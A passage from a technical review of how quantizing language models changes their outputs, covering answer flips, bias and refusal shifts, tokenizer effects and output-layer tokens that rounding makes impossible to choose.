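| Q3_K (3 bits) | 64.6% | 61.8% | 19.3% | 2.8% |
| Q2_K (2 bits) | 62.8% | 59.3% | 21.8% | 3.5% |

A difference in test setup between the original and the quantized builds probably explains most of the 17-point drop in agreement at 8 bits. Agreement falls no further between 8 and 3 bits, and 8-bit rounding changes little in other studies. Perplexity on Wikipedia text follows the same pattern, rising from 6.45 to 8.12 at 8 bits and then only to 8.35 at 4 bits. The further loss of agreement at 2 bits is better evidence of damage from compression, because it appears between builds that ran in the same way.

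Rababah and colleagues also count a question as a flip unless both models answered it correctly. For Mistral-7B at 6 bits, they infer a flip rate of 31.8 percent from an agreement of 68.2 percent. But the 31.8 percent includes questions that both models got wrong. The original scored 80.8 percent and the compressed model 71.0 percent, so the actual flip rate is (80.8 − 68.2) + (71.0 − 68.2) = 15.4 percent.

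Their most striking example is WinoGrande, a test in which the model chooses between two meanings of a sentence. Vicuna-7B scored 52 percent both at full precision and at 6 bits, but 45 percent of its answers flipped. Guessing would score 50 percent, and two models guessing independently would differ on half of the questions. The original model showed hardly any knowledge on this test, so the flips are very little evidence that compression removed any.

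### Does a model closer to the original score better?

In Nikolić and colleagues' test, KL divergence did not predict the task scores of near-original builds, so a developer choosing among such builds would still need to run benchmarks. The same was true of all 14 distance measures they tried, including perplexity and top-token agreement. KL divergence was useful only for ruling out badly damaged builds. Among builds where it was high, higher values went with lower scores (rank correlations of −0.80 and −0.94 for the two models).

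The formula for flips and their direction helps explain the failure among near-original builds. In those builds, KL divergence correlated more closely with the number of answer flips (0.94 and 0.55) than with the share of flips that were improvements (−0.14 and −0.41).

KL divergence was no better for choosing between builds on a single prompt. Nikolić and colleagues looked at programming problems that only one of two builds solved. The build with the lower divergence on a problem solved it only 42 to 49 percent of the time, slightly worse than chance. They suggest that code can still work when tokens change because many different programs can do the same job.

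Each near-original group had only 16 or 17 builds, so the test could have missed a modest relation. All four researchers also work at ByteShape, whose own builds were among those tested. Still, the result agrees with the reasoning behind the formula. A distance has no sign, so it can't by itself show whether a change is good or bad.

### Social bias

An unchanged average is less reassuring for behavior such as bias, because the flips may affect different people. *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models* (Hua, Lotfi and Chen, 2026) compared ten models with 50 quantized versions on 13 sets of questions. In one set of conversations, 21 percent of responses flipped between biased and unbiased even where the overall bias score did not change significantly. On two multiple-choice sets, 13 to 14 percent flipped.

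Uncertainty again predicted which responses would change. Responses with high uncertainty flipped 10 to 21 percent of the time, while those with low uncertainty flipped less than 2 percent of the time on most sets. Hua and colleagues also trained a model to be less certain before quantizing it, and more of its responses flipped. This suggests that uncertainty causes flips, although the training may have changed other things too.

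Opposite changes for different groups can also cancel out. Across the quantized versions of Qwen2.5-14B, biased responses fell by 10.3 percent for short people and rose by 7 percent for men. Averaged over all the models, the changes were −1.1 and +1.6 percent. But these are two of many groups, and some large changes would appear by chance. The 21 percent also depends on how another language model classified responses as harmful, and that model overcounted changes on two of the other conversation and writing sets.

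*QuantiBias* (Ferrara, 2026) found little change in open-ended answers down to 4 bits. Ferrara asked Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma-4-31B to continue articles that opened with a stereotype, and measured how often they challenged, corrected or declined it. Between 8.5 and 4.0 bits per weight, that share moved by −1.1 to +4.4 points. He calculated the bits per weight from the model files, because builds labelled "3-bit" stored 4.0 and 4.3 bits.

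At 2.8 bits and below, rebuttals fell by 25 to 54 points. Two Qwen builds often just repeated the opening they had received. Gemma at 2.2 bits and a related Qwen model trained to work at 1 bit kept writing but endorsed the stereotype more often, by 17 and 20 points in the main judge model's scores. Gemma's increase was only 5 points in a second judge's scores. Refusal and multiple-choice tests shifted by just 3 to 8 points in these two models, so a developer who relied on those tests would have underestimated the change.

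### Refusal

Chat models learn to refuse harmful requests and sometimes refuse harmless ones as well. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) measured these unnecessary refusals with 250 safe prompts. The average refusal rate over all models rose only from 18.6 percent at 16 bits to 19.1 percent at 4 bits, but the rate rose by 22.4 points in Qwen2.5-0.5B and fell by 15.2 points in Qwen2.5-1.5B. Two other models also changed significantly at 4 bits, one in each direction, while no model changed significantly at 8 bits.

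Changes can also cancel out within a single model. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) compressed the internal states that a model stores while it processes a text, but not its weights. With these states at 4 bits, Mistral-7B refused 33.4 percent of 320 harmful requests, compared with 35.6 percent before compression. This small difference hides 23 requests that the model had refused and now complied with, or 20.2 percent of its original refusals, because it also added 16 new refusals. Those new refusals don't undo the harm that complying with the other 23 requests can do.

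Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, tried to separate random flips in individual replies from a real change in refusal. He tested three chat models with 3 to 4 billion weights, using 8-bit builds as a baseline. In one test, 8-bit rounding changed whether the reply counted as harmful for 3 to 10 percent of prompts, but the overall rates of harmful replies changed by at most 1.2 percentage points, which is within the margin of error.

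At 4 bits, two of the three models shifted, in opposite directions. Llama-3.2-3B became more cautious on prompts worded to get around refusal, with compliance falling from 45.0 to 34.8 percent. It also refused 5.7 percentage points more of the harmless requests written in a similar style, so it had not simply become better at recognizing harm. Qwen2.5-3B became less cautious in a test that supplied the beginning of a compliant reply, with harmful continuations rising from 18.0 to 24.2 percent.

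Kaya then checked whether any error of the same size would have this effect. He made six copies of each model with the rounding errors shuffled or replaced by random noise, and their average shift was close to zero. But adding half of the real rounding error to Llama-3.2-3B's weights reduced compliance by 5.8 points, and doubling the error increased the effect. The change therefore came from the particular pattern of errors in that build. Q4_K_M builds of the same two models have a different pattern, and neither shifted significantly, although 12 to 16 percent of their individual results changed.

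### Harmless noise or a different model?

One view is that a 4-bit model with the same average score is a good substitute for the original. Most answers that flip are ones the original was unsure about, so its own answer was not very dependable either. Users already accept similar variation when they sample. In Ferrara's test of Qwen models quantized to between 8 and 4 bits, quantization changed whether any of five sampled answers endorsed a stereotype on 9 to 13 percent of prompts, about as many as repeated sampling would change. *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) found that disagreement between two quantized copies of a small model adds almost no information about which answers are wrong beyond the model's own uncertainty.

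Ferrara (2026), in *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship*, takes the other view, that a changed model needs its own evaluation. He argues that test results apply only to the build the evaluator ran, and that regulators should require developers to name that build. His benchmark supports this strongly below 2.8 bits but much less at 4 bits and above. A better argument for testing 4-bit builds is that a build's rounding errors stay fixed, while sampling draws new random numbers each time. If those errors make a model refuse more often, every user of that build gets the same tendency, and repeated sampling will not average it away.

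A suitable test could settle the question for a particular build and task. Singh recommends choosing in advance the largest difference in accuracy that would be acceptable, then testing both models on the same questions. The compressed model passes if the 90 percent confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within that margin. For an 80 percent chance of passing when there is no true difference, the test needs about

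number of questions = flip rate × (2.49 / margin)²

With a flip rate of 10 percent and a margin of 2 points, the test needs about 1,550 questions. A margin of 1 point needs four times as many. With the 2-point margin and the 1,000 questions of the earlier example, a model would pass only if the measured difference were below about 0.4 points. Singh checked 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as its original. None came with a margin set in advance or with the question-level results that others would need to check it.

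If a compressed model passes such tests on the tasks and groups that matter to users, with no more flips than repeated sampling causes, that would be a reason to treat the flips as noise. A shift in one direction that reappears on new prompts and exceeds the 8-bit baseline would be a reason to evaluate the compressed model separately. Kaya's Llama-3.2-3B build shows such a shift, which he first saw on 200 prompts and then confirmed on 400 others. The Q4_K_M build of the same model does not, so even a careful evaluation of one 4-bit build may not apply to another.

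## Arguments about the tokenizer: how cutting text into pieces could amplify divergence

Compression disturbs the logits whatever the tokens stand for. The tokenizer could still affect how much this matters, because it determines which candidates compete at each step and how much text each choice adds. There are four main arguments that the tokenizer makes divergence worse. One direct test found no effect of vocabulary size, but nobody appears to have tested any of the four arguments on compressed models, so the evidence comes from related experiments, nearly all of which involved no compression.

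### More tokens, more chances to diverge

If a tokenizer cuts words into more pieces, the model has to predict more tokens to write the same text. Suppose 1 percent of tokens flip. At 1.2 tokens per word, 100 words take 120 tokens, and the chance that none of them flips is 0.99^120, or 0.30. At 4 tokens per word, the chance is 0.99^400, or 0.02. On this argument, compression would be much less faithful in languages with many tokens per word.

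The weak point is the assumption that the flip rate stays at 1 percent as the tokens get shorter. Suppose a model gives "salty" a probability of 0.39 as a single token. If the tokenizer cuts the word into "sal" and "ty", the same probability becomes a product, for example

P("sal") × P("ty" after "sal") = 0.40 × 0.975 = 0.39

Nearly all the uncertainty is now in the first piece. At the second piece, the logit for "ty" is at least 3.7 higher than any other, so a shift of 0.25 in the gap can't change which token is chosen. At 4 tokens per word, the two tokenizers would be equally fragile if the average flip rate fell to 0.3 percent per token, as it would if the first piece of each word flipped 1.2 percent of the time and the other three never did.

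The closest evidence comes from *Byte Language Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026). They trained some models on single bytes and others on ordinary tokens from a vocabulary of 49,152. Then they gave the same text to a small model and a model with 1 billion weights, and measured how far the two models went before choosing different next tokens.

| Small model | Type of token | Same choice per token | Tokens before disagreement | Bytes before disagreement |
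|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 million weights | bytes | 90.6% | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| 200 million weights | ordinary | 74.1% | 2.8 | 9.5 |
| 50 million weights | bytes | 84.6% | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| 50 million weights | ordinary | 62.0% | 1.6 | 5.1 |

The byte models in the first row covered as much text before disagreeing as the models with ordinary tokens. If only the number of tokens mattered, they would have disagreed after about three bytes. Most bytes are easy to predict. The larger byte model gave 57 percent of them a probability above 93 percent. The difficult bytes were concentrated near the start of new units of text.

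These pairs of models differ in size and training, so their disagreements may not resemble those caused by rounding. The small models also disagree with the large ones far more often than a good 4-bit build disagrees with its original. But the result is strong evidence against assuming a constant flip rate per token.

The objection is strongest when later pieces only complete a spelling, which makes them predictable. But each digit of an unfamiliar number can be a new choice, and so can each ending in a language like Turkish, where one word may express what takes several in English. In a language the model handles poorly, even the pieces that complete a spelling may be hard to predict. Comparing 100 words across languages is also unfair if the words carry different amounts of content, so a proper test would use translations of the same text.

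Sampling weakens the objection further, because small drops in the probability of nearly certain pieces add up. If compression lowers the probability of each of three later pieces from 99.9 to 99.5 percent, the chance of at least one error among them rises from about 0.3 to 1.5 percent.

Researchers could settle much of this by measuring the flip rate separately for the first piece of a word and the later pieces. Felicio's main analysis of compressed models doesn't separate them, and no other published test appears to.

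### Near-duplicate tokens

Most tokenizers store a common word several times. OpenAI's cl100k tokenizer uses two different tokens for "to" in "to be or not to be", because only the second "to" has a space before it. *Explicit Boundary Markers for Subword Vocabularies* (Land and Meister, 2026) counts up to six entries for a word: lower case, title case and upper case, each with and without a leading space. cl100k stores 3,784 of the 10,000 most frequent English words whole, in an average of 4.2 forms each.

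Schäfer, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *On the Effect of (Near) Duplicate Subwords in Language Modelling*, also counted plurals as variants. By their count, near-duplicates make up 35 percent of Llama 2's vocabulary and 46 percent of Claude 2.1's.

Such entries can split the probability of a single answer. Suppose a model answering a question gives "No" a probability of 0.36, "Yes" 0.33 and "yes" 0.31. Greedy decoding picks "No", although "Yes" and "yes" together have a probability of 0.64. If compression moves just 0.02 from "No" to "Yes", their probabilities become 0.34 and 0.35, and greedy decoding picks "Yes" instead.

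Felicio's limit implies that a flip requires a total variation of at least half the probability margin, or 0.015 here. If the vocabulary had a single entry for "yes", the margin would be 0.28 and a flip would need a total variation of at least 0.14. The split therefore makes the choice much more fragile. It also makes the original model's answer questionable, since greedy decoding picks the less probable meaning.

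The arithmetic is right, but such ties should be rare because the context usually determines which form fits. After "The soup was too", the next word needs a leading space, so the entry for "hot" without one gets almost no probability because it would produce "toohot". Position in the sentence usually determines capitalization. Two forms are more likely to compete at the start of a reply, in a heading, or when a word has two accepted spellings, such as "modeling" and "modelling". Even then, training on a consistent style probably favors one form.

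Schäfer and colleagues tested how interchangeable these entries are. They first gave every entry in a 16,000-token vocabulary an exact duplicate and chose between the two at random throughout the training text. The model needed about 17 percent more data to reach the same quality as one trained without duplicates. The input vectors of an entry and its duplicate had an average similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction, so the model had learned much of the equivalence but not all of it.

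Merging real near-duplicates instead, such as "now" and "Now", made the models considerably worse. Merging should have helped if the forms were interchangeable, so spaces and capital letters probably carry information the model uses.

Land and Meister avoided this loss of information by marking word boundaries with a separate symbol, so a whole word no longer needed separate entries with and without a space. With byte-pair encoding, this lowered the prediction loss by 0.6 to 1.0 percent for English. Russian also improved, but Korean did not change significantly. Duplication therefore makes training somewhat less effective, though the effect was small in these tests.

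Splitting does more harm in some search systems, which match a query to documents by comparing vocabulary entries. In these systems, "paris" in a query doesn't match "Paris" in a document unless the model gives weight to both forms. *SPARSEUP* (2026) merged the variants in the output of one such model, reducing about 50,000 entries to 34,000, and search quality improved by about 1.5 points. When a language model chooses its next token, the preceding character rules out most variants.

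None of these experiments involved compression. A direct test could add up the probabilities of all variants of a word, as Schäfer and colleagues did to calculate perplexity, and then count flips again. The count would fall if many flips were only between variants of the same word. In cases like the "No" and "Yes" example, the most probable token would flip but the most probable word would stay the same.

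### Finishing the wrong word

Standard decoding never revises a token, so a wrong first token limits how the word can continue. If compression changes the first digit of a number from 5 to 4, no later digit can correct it.

A wrong token can restrict what follows more than its letters do. *Bolmo* (Minixhofer, Murray and colleagues, 2025) explains this with the text "Hello Wor!". A typical tokenizer cuts it into "Hello", " Wor" and "!", but in "Hello World!" it uses a single token for " World". In training, the model therefore sees " Wor" as a separate token only when "ld" does not follow, and it learns that "ld" is unlikely to come next. If it later chooses " Wor" by mistake, it is unlikely to complete the word as "World", although the letters would allow it.

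In *Decoupling the Benefits of Subword Tokenization for Language Model Training*, Gigant, Peng and Quesnelle (2026) measured how informative token boundaries are by training byte-level models with 1.7 billion weights and marking where Llama 3's tokenizer would begin or end a token. Marking the ends reduced the prediction loss more than marking the beginnings, because where a token ends depends on the letters that come next.

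A model can have trouble when it is forced to continue from an awkward piece of text. *Adapting Large Language Models for Character-based Augmentative and Alternative Communication* (2025), which studied typing aids for people who have difficulty speaking, reports that models struggled to continue from the tokens of a half-typed word such as "yesterday". Removing those tokens and letting the model split the whole word afresh worked better. But the user's typing determined where those words broke off. When two tokens are nearly tied in a compressed model, the one it picks is usually also a plausible choice for the original, so it is more likely to be a normal way to begin a word.

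It is also unclear that pieces are worse than whole words in this respect. A wrong whole word is just as permanent, and a short piece leaves more options open. Shorter pieces can even make a choice safer by combining the probabilities of words that begin alike. Take the earlier numbers again, now for the words "hot" (0.36), "salty" (0.33) and "salted" (0.31):

| | Whole words | Words cut after "salt" |
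|---|---|---|
| First choice | "hot" 0.36, "salty" 0.33, "salted" 0.31 | "salt" 0.64, "hot" 0.36 |
| Second choice | none | "y" 0.52, "ed" 0.48 |
| Greedy result | "hot" | "salty" |
| Most likely change | "hot" to "salty" | "salty" to "salted" |

A small error can change what is wrong with the soup when the tokenizer uses whole words, but is more likely to change only the word's ending when it uses pieces. Other words would give the opposite result, such as two with unrelated meanings that share a beginning. So the tokenizer affects where near-ties between tokens occur, but this doesn't show that finer cutting makes them more frequent or more harmful. Nobody appears to have measured how often a compressed model departs from the original's choice partway through a word, or how often the rest of the word then goes wrong.

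### The same text in different pieces

A tokenizer cuts a given text in one standard way, but its vocabulary usually allows many others. If "dogs", "dog" and "s" are all in the vocabulary, a model can write "dogs" as one token or two. The tokenizer applies the standard cut to the text the model reads, but the model doesn't have to follow it when writing.

Suppose the original model would choose the token "dogs", but compression makes "dog" slightly more likely. If the compressed model adds "s" next, the text is the same as the original's, though a flip count still includes the change. The model may also treat "dog" as a complete word and go on to describe one dog. The pattern Minixhofer and colleagues describe makes the second outcome more likely, because the token "dog" followed by the token "s" would rarely occur in training.

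Models sometimes write words using nonstandard tokens. *Say Anything but This* (2026) compared the tokens for a word in the prompt with the tokens the model used for it in the output. When the number of tokens differed, the model more often used extra tokens than fewer. Pairs of tokens that differ only in a leading space were a major source of failures.

An unusual cut could then affect the rest of the answer, because the model reads its own tokens as input. Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, tested how unusual cuts in prompts affect scores in 27 languages. They kept each prompt's text the same but cut it at random into other valid tokens, or into single characters. The table shows the average drop in score over six tasks, relative to the standard cut.

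| Model | Random cut | Single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23.8% | 41.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 11.4% | 16.1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 9.9% | 20.9% |

Performance tended to drop more in languages that the tokenizer already cuts finely, and comparatively little in English. Random cuts usually make the prompt longer, which could by itself explain the drop. To check, Ghosh and Jyothi repeated one task with random cuts that kept the prompt within 5 percent of its standard length. Most of the drop remained, so the position of the cuts matters as well as their number.

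Training the Qwen model on each example cut into tokens in several ways raised its accuracy on randomly cut prompts from 71.8 to 74.8 percent. But accuracy on standard prompts rose too, so the relative drop from standard to randomly cut prompts stayed at about 8.6 percent.

These disturbances are much larger than those a token flip causes. Ghosh and Jyothi recut the whole prompt, including the instructions and answer options, whereas a flip normally changes how the model writes one word. Scores also fell less when the cut was closer to the standard one. They tested no compressed models, so their results can't show whether compression makes unusual cuts more common or makes a model less able to handle them.

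### A model that writes one byte at a time

A byte-level model has no near-duplicate words and only one way to cut a text. But it needs far more tokens, and it commits to a word one byte at a time. If either of these last two properties were a serious problem in itself, the problem should be most visible in byte-level models.

In *One Byte, One Token*, Zhang, Tong and colleagues converted Qwen3.8-27B, a 27-billion-weight model, to use bytes as tokens in November 2026. They cut its vocabulary from 248,320 entries to 384, kept the layers between the input embedding and the output layer, and continued training on 4.77 gigabytes of text. The same text now takes three to four times as many tokens.

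When neither model wrote out its reasoning, the converted model's scores on two mathematics tests, a programming test and a test of professional knowledge were statistically indistinguishable from the original's. It lost 4 to 6 points on a Chinese exam and on following instructions. Zhang and colleagues also asked both models to copy 12,126 Chinese characters, twice each, in groups of 20. Most Chinese characters take three bytes, so the byte model, running without sampling, had to make about 60 choices per group and over 72,000 in all. It got one character wrong, and the original got three wrong. Copying is an easy task, but the result shows that many steps do little harm when each is nearly certain.

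Some earlier pilot versions did much worse. In one test on difficult science questions, using greedy decoding, 34 of 198 responses (17 percent) reached the 16,384-byte limit without giving an answer. The original model had no such failures. About half of the 34 responses repeated the same characters over and over, and the others kept reconsidering the problem.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the loops partly to the bytes. Each step within a character is almost deterministic, so once greedy decoding enters a short cycle, there is no randomness to break it. Switching to sampling reduced the failures from 34 to 24. They also blame the training, which included no examples that taught the model to stop after a very long chain of thought. The pilot models' vocabulary had also changed drastically, so the 17 percent can't be attributed to token length alone. In the main tests with reasoning, the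 final model hit the limit no more often than the original did, but the problem remained in two other tasks, deleting a word from a sentence and judging which words have similar spellings.

A small vocabulary also makes loops harder to suppress. Many programs discourage repetition by lowering the logit of every token that has already appeared. When the vocabulary is only 256 bytes, all the common ones appear within a few steps, so the penalty lowers them together and leaves their order nearly unchanged. Zhang and colleagues found that the penalty had no effect on their model's repetition.

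Sampling caused a different error. When a character takes several bytes, the sampler has several chances to make a mistake, and a multiplication sign occasionally came out as a geometric shape that begins with the same byte. The first piece was right but a later one was wrong, which is supposed to be rare because the later pieces are nearly certain. A filter can block byte sequences that form no character, but it can't detect a valid character in the wrong place.

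Zhang and colleagues ran both models with 8-bit weights. In a small test of compression, rounding the byte model's weights from 16 to 8 bits changed its prediction loss by at most 0.002 bits per byte on four kinds of text. This suggests that average quality barely changed, but they report no flip rate. A stronger test would round both models to 4 bits and compare how many characters each writes before its text differs from that of its own 16-bit version.

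## Analysis of the output layer: tokens a quantized model can no longer choose

Rounding the output layer can leave a token unable to rank first, whatever text comes before it. Such silenced tokens are a demonstrated link between a model's vocabulary and the effects of compression, but at 8 bits they seem to change almost nothing that a model writes.

### Why a token in the middle can never win

In the toy output layer below, each row has only two numbers, and multiplying it by the internal state h gives the token's logit.

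| Token | Row | Logit at h = (1, 1) | at h = (−1, 1) | at h = (−1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hot | (2, 0) | 2.0 | −2.0 | −2.0 |
| salty | (−1, 2) | 1.0 | 3.0 | −1.0 |
| cold | (−1, −2) | −3.0 | −1.0 | 3.0 |
| thick | (0.2, 0.4) | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.6 |

"Hot", "salty" and "cold" each win for one of these states. "Thick" loses every time, and no other state would help, because its row is a weighted average of the other three:

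0.4 × (2, 0) + 0.4 × (−1, 2) + 0.2 × (−1, −2) = (0.2, 0.4)

Its logit is therefore always the same weighted average of the other three logits, so it can't be higher than the highest of them. The first three rows, drawn as points on paper, form a triangle with "thick" inside. For larger vocabularies and longer rows, the equivalent of the triangle is the convex hull, the smallest shape without dents that contains all the other rows. Greedy decoding can't choose a token whose row lies inside the hull. Sampling can, but with a probability of at most one half, because some other token always has at least as high a logit.

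Demeter, Kimmel and Downey (2020), in *Stolen Probability*, proved this for language models and used an approximate search to find thousands of affected words in small models trained on Wikipedia text. In the better of their two model types, the 500 affected words with the highest peak probabilities had an average peak of 0.4 percent when each row had 50 numbers and 40 percent when each had 200, so the problem became less severe as the rows grew longer.

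*Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice* (Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez, 2022) develops an exact test and applies it to released models. For each token, the program starts from a state that points along that token's row. If another token scores higher, the program reflects the state across the boundary between the two tokens and tries again, up to 2,500 times. For the few tokens left over, a slower method either finds a state in which the token scores highest or proves that none exists.

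Grivas and colleagues found no silenced tokens in seven language models, including GPT-2. Of 143 translation models, 13 had some, mostly single characters and noise. *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?*, which used the same code in 2023, found none in two further models. Silenced tokens are rare largely because each token's row in the output layer has many dimensions, which give it more directions in which to stick out beyond the other rows. With 10,000 random rows, Grivas and colleagues expect silenced tokens to disappear at about 30 dimensions, and real models have hundreds or thousands.

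### How rounding makes rows identical

Quantization can make a token impossible to choose by making its row identical to another token's. For example, the row (0.30, 0.31) gives a higher logit than (0.31, 0.30) when the internal state h is (−1, 1), and a lower one when h is (1, −1). On a grid with steps of 0.05, both rows become (0.30, 0.30), so the two tokens get the same logit for every h. Neither can then be the unique top choice. A program that breaks ties by ID number could still produce the token with the lower ID, but never the other one.

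Two rows of the output layer collide only if each of the hundreds or thousands of numbers in one row rounds to the same value as its counterpart in the other. This is extremely unlikely for two common words at 8 bits. It mostly happens to rows that were already nearly identical. Many of those rows belong to under-trained tokens, which were rare or absent in the model's training text.

Under-trained tokens exist because developers build the tokenizer separately from the model, often from different text. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) traced several very long tokens in StarCoder2, a programming model, to a single document that demonstrated long variable names in Java. Byte-pair encoding also keeps the intermediate pieces it merges into longer tokens. GPT-2's vocabulary contains the username "TheNitromeFan" and also "TheNitrome", which the tokenizer hardly ever uses on its own.

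Training makes the output-layer rows of tokens that never occur in the training data more alike. Each step raises the logit of the correct next token and lowers the others. A token that never occurs is never correct, so its row receives almost the same updates as the rows of other absent tokens.

Land and Bartolo used this to find under-trained tokens. They averaged the rows of tokens known to be unused and measured how closely every other row pointed in the direction of that average. For models with a separate input matrix, they instead looked for unusually short input vectors. They then prompted the model to repeat each token in the most suspicious 2 percent of the vocabulary, and counted a token as confirmed if its probability never reached 1 percent. Confirmed tokens typically made up 0.1 to 1 percent of a vocabulary.

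### Counting silenced tokens

Pappalardo (2026), in *Estimating Silenced Tokens in Quantized LLMs*, measured how many tokens quantization silences. An exact test of every row would take too long for a vocabulary of 150,000, so he used three quicker checks:

- If a search finds an internal state for which the token strictly beats all the others, the token is safe. A single matrix multiplication confirms the result.
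- If the search fails, a second calculation tries to write the row as a weighted average of other rows. This gives an upper limit u on the row's distance from the hull of the others, and the token can never win by more than u times the length of h. Pappalardo flags the token, since a tiny win might still be possible.
- If the row is identical to another, bit for bit, the token is certainly silenced.

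The identical rows give a minimum count, and adding the flagged ones gives a maximum. Down to 3 bits, the two nearly always agree.

He rounded the weights of GPT-2, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-0.5B to 8, 4, 3 and 2 bits, without calibration. The rounding grids were either centered on zero or shifted to fit the weights, with one scale for the whole matrix or one for each row. He also tested larger models with the Llama and Qwen vocabularies. The table shows how many tokens could be chosen before 8-bit rounding but not after, using a centered grid and one scale per matrix. Reserved tokens are placeholders and control symbols, and padding rows are extra rows that belong to no token.

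| Model | Vocabulary | Newly silenced | Reserved or padding | Thai | Other non-Latin scripts | Latin | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 128,000 | 264 | 235 | 0 | 5 | 9 | 15 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 128,000 | 287 | 254 | 0 | 5 | 9 | 19 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 152,000 | 834 | 138 | 550 | 123 | 12 | 11 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 152,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
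| Qwen2.5-7B | 152,000 | 298 | 47 | 196 | 43 | 5 | 7 |

Across all the 8-bit grids, Llama-3.2-1B had between 160 and 284 silenced tokens, and Qwen2.5-0.5B had between 830 and 834. Neither Llama model had any at full precision.

Rounding more coarsely than 8 bits made surprisingly few additional tokens impossible to choose. With one scale per row, Llama-3.2-1B lost 290 tokens at 4 bits and 322 at 3 bits, while Qwen2.5-0.5B lost 837 and 844. Most of the vulnerable rows had evidently merged by 8 bits. GPT-2 lost no tokens down to 4 bits, but it lost 175 at 3 bits with one scale for the whole matrix.

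The silenced tokens in the Llama and Qwen models have unusually short rows. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, their median length is 0.31, compared with 0.46 for the rest. A randomly chosen silenced token has a shorter row than a randomly chosen safe token 99 percent of the time. About 1,400 short rows already form a tight cluster in the original model, and 8-bit rounding merges neighboring rows with it. The median Thai row is only 0.30 long, which explains why Thai tokens account for so many of the losses. Korean, Hebrew, Arabic and Chinese rows have median lengths much closer to the overall median, so only some of those tokens are vulnerable.

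Pappalardo also combined the silenced tokens from all the bit widths and grids. By this count, Qwen2.5-0.5B loses 27 percent of its Korean tokens, 23 percent of its Thai tokens and 0.3 percent of its Latin ones. A single build may lose fewer, since the total includes 2-bit models. The 8-bit model in the table lost no Korean tokens.

8-bit rounding silences no new rows in Qwen2.5-1.5B because 2,233 rows, nearly all exact duplicates, are already silenced in its original output layer. Qwen2.5-0.5B has up to 1,401 silenced rows at full precision and 834 more after rounding, for a total of up to 2,235. The similar totals suggest that mostly the same tokens are affected in both models, and that the smaller model could still choose more of them before rounding.

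Better rounding methods reduce the number of tokens a quantized model can no longer choose, but don't always bring it to zero. Using GPTQ with an 8-bit output layer, Llama-3.2-1B lost no tokens and Qwen2.5-0.5B lost 180. With a 4-bit output layer, they lost 91 and 796. Giving each group of 32 weights its own scale made little difference with plain rounding.

AWQ made no additional tokens impossible to generate because it left the output layer at 16 bits. Bitsandbytes, a common quantization library, and the public GPTQ builds that Pappalardo inspected also leave it at 16 bits. GGUF files do round the output layer, for example to about 6 bits. Pappalardo imitated their small groups of weights but reports no counts of such tokens for an actual GGUF file.

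### Does the model need the tokens it loses?

The one clear case of harm is GPT-2 at 3 bits, where 70 of the 175 tokens the model can no longer choose are numeric, including single digits. This loss happened because the grid was so coarse that ordinary digit rows became identical, not because the rows were short. In 400 Wikipedia documents, Pappalardo found 52 positions where the original model correctly chose a digit that the 3-bit model could not produce, or 120 including longer numbers such as years.

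But GPT-2 was already unusable at that point, and restoring the digits would not have fixed it. Even with a separate scale for each row, which normally does less damage, its perplexity rose from 51 to about 320,000 at 4 bits and to 4 × 10¹⁶ at 3 bits. GPT-2 had lost no tokens at 4 bits, so the rise in perplexity is a separate problem from the loss of tokens.

At 8 bits, the models still work and the silenced tokens hardly matter. Pappalardo checked 32 million positions in Wikipedia articles in 34 languages. For Llama-3.2-1B, Qwen2.5-0.5B and Qwen2.5-7B, a silenced token was never the correct next token.

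The tokenizers never used the silenced tokens on this text. The strings for Qwen2.5-0.5B's silenced Thai tokens occurred about 466,000 times inside longer words, but the tokenizer split those words at other points. The model can therefore still write those words with other tokens. Pappalardo presents silencing as a loss of words the model can produce, which overstates the effect in these cases.

He also tested Qwen2.5-0.5B on Belebele, a reading test with versions in many languages. The model could no longer choose 550 of the 2,550 Thai tokens in its output layer, but its Thai score rose from 32.1 to 35.3 percent. Scores did not fall in any of the ten languages. These scores are weaker evidence than the Wikipedia count. The test is multiple-choice and guessing would score 25 percent, so it could easily miss a difficulty in writing Thai.

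Some risk remains for unusual inputs. A program might rely on a rare control token, or ask the model to repeat a strange string exactly as the tokenizer would encode it. Pappalardo therefore calls the 8-bit losses a latent risk. However, the original model already has difficulty producing under-trained tokens, so rounding may remove an ability it barely had.

Tokens that a compressed model can no longer choose also explain very little of its divergence from the original. When Pappalardo quantized Qwen2.5-0.5B to 4 bits with bitsandbytes, the output layer stayed at 16 bits and no further tokens became impossible to choose. Yet 29.4 percent of the model's greedy choices changed on a set of Wikipedia documents. The original chose 1,842 different tokens that the compressed model never chose, nearly all of them Latin, but the compressed model could still have chosen them in another context.

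### Vocabulary size, unused entries or training data?

In Pappalardo's three main models, the number of tokens silenced at 8 bits rises with vocabulary size, from 0 with a vocabulary of 50,000 to 264 with 128,000 and 834 with 152,000. This suggests that vocabulary size matters, but three models are too few to separate its effect from that of their other differences.

Most of the tokens Llama loses are ones that Meta reserved. Excluding those, the 1-billion-weight model loses only 29 tokens and the 70-billion-weight model loses 33, less than 0.03 percent of the vocabulary. A developer could add the same number of placeholders to a small vocabulary. The three Qwen models share a vocabulary, but their rows did not all collapse to the same extent, so training matters too.

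Land and Bartolo studied many more vocabularies. They counted under-trained tokens in original models, not silenced tokens in quantized ones, but their results help show where vulnerable rows come from.

| Model | Vocabulary | Confirmed under-trained tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 50,277 | 10 |
| OLMo v1.7 7B | 50,280 | 178 |
| Llama 3 8B | 128,256 | 556 |
| Qwen1.5 32B | 151,646 | 2,450 |
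| Command R+ 104B | 255,029 | 75 |
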